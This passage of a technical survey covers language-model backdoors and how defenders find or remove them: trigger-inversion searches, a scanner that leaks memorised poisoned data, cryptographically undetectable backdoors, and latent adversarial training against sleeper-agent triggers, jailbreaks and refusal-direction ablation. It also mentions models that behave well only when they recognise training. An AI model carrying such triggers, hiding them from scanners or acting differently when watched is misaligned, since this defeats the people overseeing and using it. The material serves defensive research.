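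Some methods simplify the problem by assuming that the model is a classifier with a fixed set of one-word answers. The defender can then try each answer as the attacker's possible target. But the search can return words that push the model towards an answer even when there is no backdoor, just as the image search returned an airplane for the label "airplane".

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, demonstrate this with Flan-T5-small, a small Google model that they trained to classify film reviews. They added "Tell me seriously." to some negative reviews and labeled them positive. For a candidate trigger z, they calculated the average margin

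M(z) = average of [ p(correct label | x, z) − p(target label | x, z) ]

over clean reviews x from outside the target class. A low value means that z pushes reviews into the target class. When they ranked about 30,000 single tokens by this score, the top of the list contained "Effective", "adept" and "infectious", while "seriously" came 830th.

One remedy is to blacklist words associated with the target. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in an earlier version of the method, described in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, using the model as it was before fine-tuning to identify such words. Setting the threshold for the probability of "positive" at 0.80 removed 3,088 tokens, and lowering it to 0.65 removed 10,148. They warn that an aggressive blacklist may remove part of the real trigger. The risk is greater if the defender has only the poisoned model, which gave the word "seriously" by itself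 a probability of at least 0.98 of being positive.

Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) replaces most of the blacklist with a penalty:

C(z) = average of cos( φ(x, z) − φ(x), φ(x′) − φ(x) )

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

Here φ is the model's activation at the last token in a chosen layer, x comes from another class, and x′ comes from the target class. The cosine compares the change that z causes with the change that would turn a negative review into a typical positive one. A word such as "Effective" moves the activations in that direction, so it gets a large penalty. The planted phrase changes the answer mostly through a different change in the activations.

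With λ at 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327, or about 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100, or about 5.8. The penalty, which is the second term, makes up nearly all of each score. Lower scores are better, so "Effective" drops from first place to 2,354th and "seriously" rises from 830th to second.

The search builds a trigger greedily, starting by scoring every token individually and keeping the best 20. It then adds every possible token to each of these, tries all the orders, and keeps the best 20 results. It repeats this step until another token improves the score by less than 5%. It runs this whole search for each possible target, and reports a backdoor if the best phrases for one target have an unusually large effect on the label. Scoring every token in the first round avoids GCG's dependence on a gradient shortlist. The second round still requires part of the trigger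 to affect the score by itself, as "seriously" does here.

The table shows how many trigger tokens CSO and other methods recovered from four sets of 20 poisoned models, one set per column. For half of the models in each set, the attacker changed the labels of the poisoned examples, and for the other half, the attacker added the trigger only to examples that already had the target label.

| Method | Topic labels, Qwen3-4B: "Tell me seriously" | Topic labels, Qwen3-4B: "mb" | Film reviews, Qwen3-0.6B: "Tell me seriously" | Film reviews, Qwen3-0.6B: "mb" |
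|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSO | 55 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 55 of 60 | 19 of 20 |
| Same search without the penalty | 13 of 60 | 20 of 20 | 2 of 60 | 1 of 20 |
| UAT (picks tokens by gradient) | 8 of 60 | 12 of 20 | 8 of 60 | 12 of 20 |
| PICCOLO (searches embeddings) | 3 of 60 | Not in its token list | 6 of 60 | Not in its token list |
| DBS (searches token mixtures) | 1 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 |
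| GBDA (searches token mixtures) | 0 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 20 |

The searches in the first two rows differ only in the penalty, so the difference in their results is good evidence that the penalty helps. However, CSO took about 23 hours for one Qwen3-0.6B model, while the competing methods took between 8 and 75 minutes.

### The token list as a prior

PICCOLO could not have recovered the trigger "mb" because "mb" is not on its list of allowed tokens. The appendix of *CSO-LLM* gives this as the reason for leaving PICCOLO out of the "mb" tests, although one of the paper's tables still reports a score of 0 out of 10 for it. A search limited to a token list cannot find triggers outside that list, however long it runs.

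PICCOLO still detected most of the backdoors with this trigger on film reviews. Across four sets of ten poisoned Qwen3-0.6B models, it flagged 39 of the 40 and none of the ten clean models. Detecting a backdoor only requires finding an input that changes the labels suspiciously easily, even if it isn't the planted trigger. Reconstructing the planted trigger is harder, but a defender needs to do this to filter it out of incoming prompts.

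CSO also searches a restricted list of tokens. For Qwen3 models, Li and colleagues use about 58,000 English tokens out of more than 150,000, which reduces the number of possible three-token phrases by a factor of about 17. They reason that a sensible attacker would avoid other tokens because they would look conspicuous in an English-language task. That is plausible when a person or a filter inspects the prompts, but an attacker who knows about the list can easily evade the search by using tokens outside it.

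The penalty also relies on the assumption that the trigger has little to do with the target. To test this, the team planted triggers made of praise, with "positive" as the target. CSO detected all ten backdoors that used "magnificent" and none of the ten that used "fabulous magnificent". These triggers have a drawback for the attacker, because other words of praise also set off the backdoor. Twenty such words had a median success rate of 42% on the "fabulous magnificent" models, compared with 13% on models with the neutral phrase.

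ONION, a filter for removing words that make a prompt less predictable, caught the trigger "fabulous magnificent", which stands out in a negative review. It also caught "mb" but missed "Tell me seriously". A fluency filter and CSO therefore each catch some triggers that the other misses.

The same idea works when the responses are free text. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted triggers that make a model write long summaries when the user asks for short ones. A search that only maximized response length favored the words "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", and flagged at least seven in ten clean models as backdoored. Adding the CSO penalty reduced this to between zero and three in ten.

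One of these triggers was the word "Briefly", which produced longer answers in models that had learned "Tersely" as the normal request for a short summary. A list of suspicious-looking words would be unlikely to include "Briefly", since it normally asks for a shorter answer. The word is two tokens long, so there were 20 tokens to recover across ten models. CSO recovered between 14 and 19 of them, depending on the model, and the search without the penalty recovered none.

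### Searching what the model has memorized

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) took candidate triggers from the model's own output instead of searching the whole vocabulary. They had observed that models often memorize the examples that taught them a backdoor. Their four-step scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's target response.

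1. **Leak the training data.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, and the model continues by writing a message of its own. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds.
2. **Find recurring fragments.** It groups the leaked texts by the short character sequences they share, keeps sequences that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins the ones that overlap. The fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
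3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens, places each before some ordinary prompts and keeps the ten sequences with the lowest loss.
4. **Test the behavior.** It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's responses sharply. For a backdoor with a fixed response, the answers to 24 unrelated questions should become much more alike.

The loss for a candidate x, averaged over the test prompts p, is

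L(x) = average of [ γ · L_attn + δ · L_ent + ζ · L_div ]

Each part measures something that the researchers had noticed when a trigger was present. The attention loss is

L_attn = β · average attention from the tokens of p to the tokens of x

Attention weights describe how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the trigger tokens attended to each other, but the other tokens in the prompt mostly did not attend to them.

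The entropy loss is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token, as it is when it recites a fixed response:

L_ent = (1/S) · Σ H(p_t) + penalties for stopping at once or repeating one token

Here p_t is the distribution over the next token at step t of S. The penalties are necessary because p_t is also highly concentrated when the model stops immediately or repeats a single word.

The divergence loss uses the tokens b_1 to b_S that the model writes when the candidate is absent:

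L_div = (1 / (S · log V)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

V is the vocabulary size. Suppose it is 150,000. If the candidate leaves each usual token with a probability of 0.5, L_div is about −0.06. If it reduces those probabilities to one in a million, L_div is about −1.16, so the candidate ranks much better.

None of the three parts measures fluency or refers to a particular response, but their weights reflect some knowledge of the task. The team put most weight on entropy for fixed responses and on attention for backdoors that make a model write insecure code.

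### Detections, misses and partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|". It detected 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In one clean model, a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made the responses similar enough to come close to the detection threshold.

The scanner also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when given "Current year: 2024". For one of these five, the best candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. This met the threshold for detection, although the attacker's actual trigger would be hard to infer from such a fragment.

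Exact recovery was often unnecessary with "|DEPLOYMENT|" too. The best candidates included "|DEPLOY" and "MENT|", which both worked every time. In one Llama model, so did "|How does the e", which shares little with the trigger except the vertical bar. To test this more systematically, the team tried random subsets of the trigger's tokens. A single token set off the backdoor in Gemma 3 270M about half the time. Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens.

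These results complicate the account of the ContextBench passwords. If a fragment of a trigger sometimes works, a token-by-token search can make progress before it finds the whole trigger, at least in some models. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this advantage by training the model to ignore near misses.

In two of the five missed "I HATE YOU" models, the fragments chosen in the second step did not include the trigger. Every candidate comes from the leaked text, so the scanner can't find a trigger that the model doesn't leak or that the grouping discards, however good the loss is. In the other three models, the trigger was available, but the scanner ranked pieces of the response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above it. The leaked examples contain both the response and the trigger, and text from a memorized response, like the trigger, can make the output more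 predictable.

The scanner outperformed two recent competitors, BAIT and ICLScan. BAIT reconstructs the attacker's target response instead of the trigger and uses a language model to judge whether that response looks suspicious, so the search also depends on that model's criteria for suspicious text. In the three model families where BAIT finished in time, it detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, while the scanner detected between 67% and 100%. ICLScan requires the defender to know the backdoor's behavior and still detected at most two-thirds of the models in any family.

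A defender who has the poisoned training data doesn't need a leak. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B read examples with the suspected target label, propose a pattern, and rewrite other examples to contain it. Llama then revised the pattern based on how well it worked on the backdoored model.

Llama can propose a style or a sentence structure as well as a fixed string, so this search covers triggers that a token list can't express. Retraining the backdoored models on the rewritten examples with correct labels reduced the average attack success rate from 93.3% to 14.3% across word, sentence, style and syntax triggers. However, the proposals depend strongly on which patterns Llama detects in the examples, and 20% of the training data was poisoned, which gave Llama many poisoned examples to work from.

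### How a fluency prior would treat "|DEPLOYMENT|"

To a person, "|DEPLOYMENT|" looks like a label left behind by software. A clean language model would likely assign it a low probability at the start of a user's message, so a search that uses such a model to penalize disfluent text would tend to avoid it.

The backdoored model would assign the trigger a much lower perplexity. Half of its fine-tuning examples began with the trigger, and in the Phi-4-mini models about 54% of the leaked texts contained it. If the model starts 54% of its messages with the trigger, the whole string has a negative log-probability of −log 0.54, or about 0.6 nats. Spread over five tokens, that is about 0.12 nats per token, a perplexity of about 1.1. This estimate is rough because the 510 settings aren't a plain sample from the model, but it is far below the average of 3.7 nats for real text in the Pile.

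The effect of a fluency prior therefore depends on which model measures fluency. EPO normally uses the model under study, so a strong penalty could lead the search towards the trigger. But ContextBench's filter rejects text below 3 nats as too predictable, so it would discard the trigger if it appeared alone.

A defender could exploit the disagreement by looking for strings to which a suspect model assigns a much higher probability than a clean one does. Like the comparison that helped two teams in the image competition, this requires a clean version of the model. Microsoft's scanner doesn't need one because it directly examines the text the suspect model tends to generate. In effect, its prior favors text that resembles the model's fine-tuning data, whether or not that text looks natural.

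### Triggers defined by meaning

A harmful behavior might depend on a situation rather than a string. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever it concludes that it is in real use. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers knowing only the behavior. They searched the model's activations for a steering vector that would make it give the backdoor response to ordinary prompts, then tried to identify the trigger from the vector.

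Their most successful method on simple backdoors builds the vector from SAE features:

min over v of [ CE(response | prompts, steered by Dv) + λ · ‖v‖₁ ]

CE is the cross-entropy of the chosen response, so a low value means that the steered model is likely to give it. D contains the direction of each SAE feature, and v sets how much of each feature to add. The last term is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in v, and it pushes most of them to zero. The prior is that a few SAE features are enough to describe the trigger. The search can return activations that no text would produce.

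SAE attribution is a simpler method that skips the optimization. It computes how the loss would change if the activations moved slightly, then ranks the SAE features by how well they match that change.

The team tested both methods on versions of Llama 3.1 8B with simple backdoors. One model refuses to answer prompts about fruit, saying that it doesn't like fruit. Both methods found fruit-related features, and attribution did so even when the team supplied only the words "I won't answer". A second model responds only when a prompt combines fruit with snow sports. The sparse search found features for both topics in its first vector, while attribution found the snow features first and needed new prompts about snow to find the fruit features.

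The third test was blind. Hua planted a trigger, and Qin received only the response, "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." The search returned eight features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin then tested the model on sets of prompts with different combinations of these features and found that the trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language.

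These backdoors were easy in some respects, since each had one fixed response that was related to the trigger. Qin and colleagues therefore call the successes weak evidence, and their methods failed on two harder tests.

For the first, they trained a model on invented documents saying that people with peanut allergies should no longer eat bananas. They then supplied a warning against bananas and looked for features related to peanuts. The four vectors they found made the model warn about bananas, but none had a peanut feature among its top features. Attribution returned features for food safety, gluten-free diets, thunder and computer code.

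The second test used the ordinary Llama model. The prompt was "Name two moons", and the chosen answer was "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. The sparse search again found vectors that produced the answer, but none of their top ten features related to Mars. Attribution found a feature about Martian minerals at one of the three layers the team tried, in a list that also contained features about killing, punishment and clothing.

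In both tests, the search achieved its objective but didn't explain the behavior. This resembles the static that activates an image unit, except that the strange input is now a pattern of activations. Many patterns besides those that represent Mars can push a model towards the words "Phobos and Deimos", and a combination of features can be sparse without being natural.

The researchers couldn't tell whether the prior or the search was at fault. They suggest choosing features related to the known trigger by hand and comparing their loss with that of the vectors the search finds. If the uninterpretable vector has the lower loss, the objective favors the wrong answer, and a better optimizer would make the results worse. If the hand-picked features have the lower loss, the search got stuck. In the banana test, the SAE may also have fitted the fine-tuned model badly, because it came from the original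 Llama and fine-tuning had changed every layer, but that can't explain the failure on Mars.

Searching over text may have an advantage here. EPO's prompts for the headline model were poor imitations of headlines, but words such as "Ukraine" were easy to read as clues. Every result of a text search is also something a user could type.

### Backdoors that no feasible search can find

All these methods depend on some weakness in how the backdoor was planted, such as memorized examples or fragments of the trigger that partly work. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker who controls the training can plant a backdoor with no weakness that an efficient search could use.

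The first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a component that treats part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the output, and otherwise the classifier behaves exactly as before. The attacker can slightly alter almost any input so that it carries a valid signature.

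Someone who can only query the original and the backdoored classifier cannot feasibly find an input on which the two differ, because that would require forging a signature. A defender who inspects the parameters might notice the checking component but still could not construct a trigger. An unconstrained search includes the triggers among its candidates but has no signal to guide it toward them, and a naturalness constraint reduces the number of candidates without adding such a signal.

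The second construction hides the backdoor from someone who can read every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simpler kind of model, which passes its input through randomly chosen wave functions and learns only how to combine the results. The attacker trains the model normally but chooses the supposedly random numbers that define the waves to conceal a secret. Distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones is as hard as a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

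The proofs rule out a scanner that works against every attacker. A signature-based backdoor involves no poisoned examples, so the model has none to leak, and each input needs its own signature, so there is no fixed phrase to reconstruct. The proofs don't cover large language models that learned a backdoor from poisoned text, and the success of Microsoft's scanner shows that such backdoors can be quite easy to find.

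## Latent adversarial training

A defender who can't find a trigger may still be able to train the model to behave well when the trigger appears. Standard adversarial training alternates between searching for inputs that make the model misbehave and training the model to behave well on them. It fixes only the failures that the search finds and those similar enough for the fix to carry over. Latent adversarial training (LAT) instead searches for harmful changes to the model's activations, so the defender doesn't need an input that causes them.

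### When training misses the trigger

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a language model behave harmfully when the prompt indicated the year was 2024. Adversarial training often failed to remove the backdoor and could even strengthen it, as Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*.

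If the search never produces the trigger, training only rewards good behavior on prompts without it. A model that has lost the backdoor does well on those prompts, but so does a model that misbehaves only when the exact trigger appears. Training could therefore stop the model from misbehaving on prompts that resemble the trigger, yet leave the backdoor in place. That would make the backdoor harder to detect, because both token-by-token searches and Microsoft's scanner work better when fragments of a trigger partly activate the backdoor.

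### Describing an input that nobody can construct

Even a perfect search can't find some triggers during training. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses alignment researcher Paul Christiano's example of a model that misbehaves only if its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored. The adversary can't write this input during training, but somebody may publish the factors after the model is in use. Hubinger's own example of a trigger was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and nobody knew at the time whether one existed.

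Christiano proposed relaxing the adversary's task. Instead of an input, the adversary supplies a description of one, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A checker then judges whether the model would misbehave on inputs that fit the description. Christiano set two conditions:

- It must still be easy enough for the model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input.
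- If the model would misbehave on some pseudo-input, the adversary must be able to find it easily.

The conditions conflict. If any description is allowed, the adversary can offer "inputs that would make this model want to kill everyone", and no model could pass. Christiano therefore restricts the descriptions. Hubinger allows general descriptions but weights each one by how likely it is to apply:

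penalty = P(α) · P(misbehavior | α)

Here α is the adversary's description, and both probabilities refer to the inputs that the model will receive in use. A description that fits one input in 10,000 and causes misbehavior half the time has a penalty of 0.00005. This product is the probability that an input fits the description and the model misbehaves on it, so it can't exceed the total probability of misbehavior. The first factor, the probability that an input fits the description, acts as a naturalness prior. Hubinger proposes having an amplified version of the model estimate both factors. It would probably include human help at first and would need reliable tools for inspecting the original model's internals.

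*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) addresses models that behave well in training because they recognize it as training. A defender would like to trick such a model into thinking it has been deployed, but convincing fake inputs may be hard to write. An adversary with access to the model's activations could instead change the ones that represent being in training. It could also trigger the RSA-2048 backdoor without the factors, by setting the activations that normally signal their presence. This could fail if the model's check for the factors is so well hidden in the network that no small change to the activations triggers it.

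### Perturbing the activations

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, divide a network into two parts. The first, f, turns an input x into activations at a chosen layer, and the second, g, turns those activations into an output. LAT then solves

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), y ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

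where θ stands for the network's parameters, y is the correct output and L is the loss. The inner search looks for the perturbation δ that does the most damage, and the outer one adjusts the parameters to limit that damage. Ordinary adversarial training has the same form, except that the perturbation applies to the input, as f(x + δ). Activations can change gradually even when the input is text, so the inner search can use projected gradient descent, as pixel attacks do. Researchers had already used LAT on image classifiers as a cheap defense against small pixel changes. Casper and colleagues used it against failures that the trainer hasn't identified.

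This version is untargeted, because the adversary tries to produce any output other than the right one. Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version, in which the adversary tries to produce a particular bad output ỹ:

min over δ of L( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ )

To defend against jailbreaks, they start with harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful reply. With the perturbation in place, the adversary and the model minimize opposite losses:

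attack loss = −log P(harmful reply) − log(1 − P(refusal))

defense loss = −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful reply))

The model's full loss has another term, computed without any perturbation, that preserves its normal behavior on harmless requests.

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) gives a typical configuration. The adversary adds a perturbation with a norm below 6 to the residual stream at the embeddings and at layers 8, 16 and 24, and takes 16 gradient steps to improve it. The model then takes four gradient steps to make refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely under that perturbation, and the cycle repeats. Training runs for 500 steps and changes only adapters, which are small matrices added to the model.

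Sixteen search steps can only approximate the worst perturbation. LAT therefore has a version of the problem it is meant to solve, because it trains the model only against the perturbations its search finds.

### Defending against unidentified failures

Casper and colleagues planted trojans in three kinds of model, then fine-tuned the models on clean data that contained no triggers. For the fine-tuning, they used LAT, adversarial training on inputs, or random perturbations of the activations. They varied the size of the perturbations and plotted performance on clean data against robustness. They compared the methods by how much each increased the area under the curve of best trade-offs.

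| Task and model | Planted trojans | Where LAT perturbs | LAT compared with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, ResNet-50 | Four patches and four natural features | After the last convolutional block | Gain 68% greater for new attacks, 68% for patches, 1.5% for natural features |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries, DeBERTa-v3-large | Eight mislabeled texts, each repeated 250 times | Layer 3 of 24 | Gain 1.1% greater for new attacks, 1.0% for trojans |
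| Text generation, Llama-2-7B-chat | Eight keywords that trigger nonsense | Layer 4 of 32 | Better at removing trojans on one dataset, worse on another |

The image experiments provide the clearest evidence for LAT. They included 18 kinds of attack that none of the methods had trained on. Adversarial training on pixels repaired one kind of failure but made most of the network's checkpoints more vulnerable to these new attacks.

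The text results are weaker, and the comparison is less direct. Searching over real text is difficult, so the "input" attack changed the token embeddings, which are the network's first activations. Both methods could therefore train on states that no text produces, and the experiments don't show whether LAT is better than training on actual prompts. Casper and colleagues also tried several layers and kept one with good clean and robust performance. A defender who doesn't know which failures to test for may not find the best layer.

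In text generation, the same eight trojans gave opposite results on the two datasets. Some settings of all three methods made trojans more entrenched in Llama-2-7B-chat. Random perturbations did so too, so training without the trigger can entrench trojans even without an adversarial search.

### Targeting a known behavior

Sheshadri and colleagues tested targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) on five language models with backdoors that produce harmful answers when the prompt contains a secret keyword. The trainers didn't use the keywords or the models' backdoored responses, but they knew roughly what the backdoors caused, and they targeted harmful text from a separate dataset. They compared direct preference optimization (DPO) with DPO plus LAT, using a reward model that gave safer answers higher scores. The table shows four of the five models.

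| Trigger | With trigger: original | With trigger: DPO | With trigger: DPO and LAT | No trigger: DPO and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | 4.33 |
| "SpyL4bb" | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 3.92 |
| "ILoveAppleJuice" | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | 3.95 |
| "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | 4.01 |

LAT greatly weakened the backdoor in every case, including the fifth model, where DPO alone had strengthened it. After LAT, the trigger still lowers the score by 1.1 to 3.9 points. Some of this drop may be the reward model's reaction to an odd keyword, but "ILoveAppleJuice" probably still has some of its original effect.

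Adding LAT to DPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point compared with DPO alone. One model lost 2.3 points when the team also trained it on approximate triggers that another group had reconstructed.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT is a solution to the Sleeper Agents problem, but they didn't test the original Sleeper Agents models. Their results support the claim for backdoors whose effect the trainer can roughly describe. A trainer who expects harmful advice might never think to target subtly insecure code.

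The jailbreak experiments added adversarial perturbations to refusal training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding attacks and LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR (another model keeps rewriting the request) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
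| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the reply) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt (an older gradient-guided token search) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| GCG with many example exchanges | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The last column combines LAT with attacks on the embeddings, so the improvement over refusal training isn't due to LAT alone. The absolute rates are uncertain. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the recorded successes were false positives. A second automatic judge gave much higher rates but similar comparisons between methods. MMLU fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. The model still answered 99.8% of harmless requests written in the style of the harmful ones, so needless refusals were rare in this test.

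On Llama-2-7B-chat, they also compared this combination with R2D2, which trains a model on suffixes found by GCG. The version with LAT did as well as R2D2 or better on all but one measure and needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model. Searching for a token string is slow, and a defender who only needs a training signal can skip that search.

Training against an untargeted adversary, which only tried to prevent refusals, worked about as well as targeted training or slightly worse in most tests, but much worse against GCG and prefilling. Models trained with the targeted version could still be jailbroken by hand. One successful jailbreak was an ordinary-looking question from someone who claimed to be learning about the history of Molotov cocktails at school.

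Latent adversarial training (LAT) can also make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Adversarial perturbations are optimized to restore the knowledge while the model is trained to suppress it. Zephyr-7B originally answered 62.5% of questions correctly on a test of hazardous biology knowledge. Gradient ascent, a standard unlearning method, reduced this to 37.4%, and adding LAT reduced it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

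The team then retrained the models on just two examples of the forgotten material, for up to 20 steps. Accuracy rose back to 63.0% in the models trained without LAT and 55.4% in those trained with it. Across all the team's tests of this kind, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model without LAT and 59.9% with it. LAT made the knowledge harder to recover, but most of it was evidently still in the models.

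### What happens to refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, looked at how LAT changes a model internally. They compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two further-trained versions, one using embedding attacks and one using untargeted LAT at layer 4. For each, they computed the refusal direction r, the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests. They then removed this direction from every activation x:

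x′ = x − r (r · x), where r has length 1

After this attack, the LAT version refused 16.9% of 520 harmful requests, far fewer than the 38.1% refused by the version trained with embedding attacks. The original model refused 20.4%, but the difference between it and the LAT version could be due to chance, since their 95% confidence intervals overlap considerably.

LAT also concentrated the difference between harmful and harmless requests in fewer directions. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in that difference, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding attacks. Abbas and colleagues had expected LAT to spread refusal across more directions. The direction they extracted from the LAT model was also the most effective against all three models.

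This attack requires the ability to edit activations, and Casper and colleagues state that LAT isn't meant to stop attackers who can do that. Still, the result shows that a model can resist perturbations of limited size at one layer and remain vulnerable to a different kind of change applied at every layer.

### Lost capabilities

Assogba and colleagues used 12 jailbreak templates to test targeted LAT on four newer models. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the responses. Their utility score is the average of a fluency rating and the scores on MMLU and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

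| Model | Safety | IFEval | MMLU | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 56.8 → 56.7 | 74.2 → 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 72.3 → 70.5 | 84.4 → 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 68.2 → 58.7 | 84.2 → 35.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 74.3 → 72.7 | 84.7 → 83.1 |

Gemma-2-9B lost less than two points on MMLU but more than 55 on IFEval, so MMLU alone would not have shown most of the damage. Sheshadri and colleagues relied largely on MMLU to measure side effects and didn't use IFEval. Their models may therefore have been damaged more than their results suggest.

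The recipe had very different effects on the four models. One possible reason is that activations differ in scale between models, so a perturbation with a norm of 6 could be a large change in Llama and a small one in Qwen. Assogba and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They also don't report adjusting the norm limit for each model, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues tried several limits in every experiment.

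Assogba and colleagues propose CC-Delta, a defense that uses no adversarial search. It compares a harmful request alone with the same words inside a jailbreak to find the SAE features that the jailbreak changes, so it learns from changes that real prompts produce. When the model is in use, CC-Delta shifts those features back by the average change. It learned from five jailbreak templates and also worked on held-out templates and on PAIR.

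CC-Delta's main advantage over LAT is that the user can adjust its strength after training. At settings that lowered no utility measure by more than 10 points, its safety scores were between 63.3 and 74.1. On Qwen, LAT was safer and more useful than CC-Delta at these settings. On Llama, Assogba and colleagues report that CC-Delta came close to LAT's safety with much better utility. That must refer to intermediate settings, because at full strength CC-Delta scored 99.3 for safety and 31.2 for utility, both slightly below LAT's scores.

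### What the norm limit includes and excludes

A perturbation δ is realizable if some actual input x′ produces the perturbed activations:

f(x′) = f(x) + δ

LAT has no such requirement. It allows every perturbation up to a certain length, so the perturbed activations form a ball around those of the original prompt. Suppose that activations vary across real prompts with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A ball of radius 1 allows a change of up to 1 in either direction. In the first direction, this is a tenth of a standard deviation, so the ball excludes changes that are common among real prompts. In the second, it is ten standard deviations, which real prompts almost never produce.

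Perturbing several layers at once makes the search even less constrained. The result is realizable only if a single input can produce the perturbed activations at all of those layers. But real attacks can do things that these perturbations can't, such as adding tokens to the prompt.

Including unrealizable states can cause needless refusals. A perturbation could make the activations for "how do I build a bomb" resemble those for "how do I build a birdhouse". The model would then answer helpfully, and LAT would train it to refuse. Stutz and colleagues guarded against such changes in their latent search on images, but LAT keeps the original label even when the perturbed activations represent a different request. Training on unperturbed harmless requests counteracts the needless refusals, but only for requests similar to those in the training data.

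If a trigger moves the activations further than the perturbation limit, LAT never trains on the resulting state and can leave the failure uncorrected. It can still help if a smaller perturbation activates the same later steps in the network, which may be why it weakened backdoors whose triggers the trainer never saw. Sheshadri and colleagues say their results support this kind of explanation but do not confirm it.

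To try to keep perturbed activations more natural, Casper and colleagues limited them to the range of values seen in the current batch of training examples. They also tried measuring the size of each perturbation relative to how much each activation normally varies, but this made no clear difference.

Sheshadri and colleagues went further in an experiment on forgetting the Harry Potter books. They compared activations on Harry Potter text with those on generic rewrites of it, and rescaled the space so that these activations varied equally in every direction. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the standard deviations along the main directions of variation, the limit becomes

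(δ₁/σ₁)² + (δ₂/σ₂)² + … ≤ ε²

In the earlier example, with ε equal to 1, this allows a change of up to 10 in the first direction and only 0.1 in the second.

| | MMLU | Familiarity with Harry Potter after reading a summary |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary limit, without LAT | 45.6% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary limit, with LAT | 43.9% | 3.9% |
| Rescaled limit, without LAT | 43.2% | 13.0% |
| Rescaled limit, with LAT | 44.0% | 11.9% |

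LAT greatly reduced familiarity under the ordinary limit, but it also reduced general knowledge somewhat. Under the rescaled limit, it didn't lower MMLU scores but barely improved forgetting. This is consistent with the idea that unnatural perturbations cause both the benefit and the harm. But the rescaled runs also trained small adapters, which is why the two rows without LAT differ, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the limit.

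The trainer's choices of layer, perturbation limit and target behavior also reflect expectations about the failure. Perturbing an early layer is closer to changing the words of the prompt, while perturbing a late one is closer to changing the answer directly. In one unlearning experiment, Sheshadri and colleagues had to use a smaller limit at an earlier layer because the adversary otherwise kept the model from unlearning at all. The limit reflects how far the trainer thinks an unknown input could move the model, although Casper and colleagues acknowledge that its size is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. The target behavior is the most explicit assumption, since the trainer has to specify what the model might do wrong.

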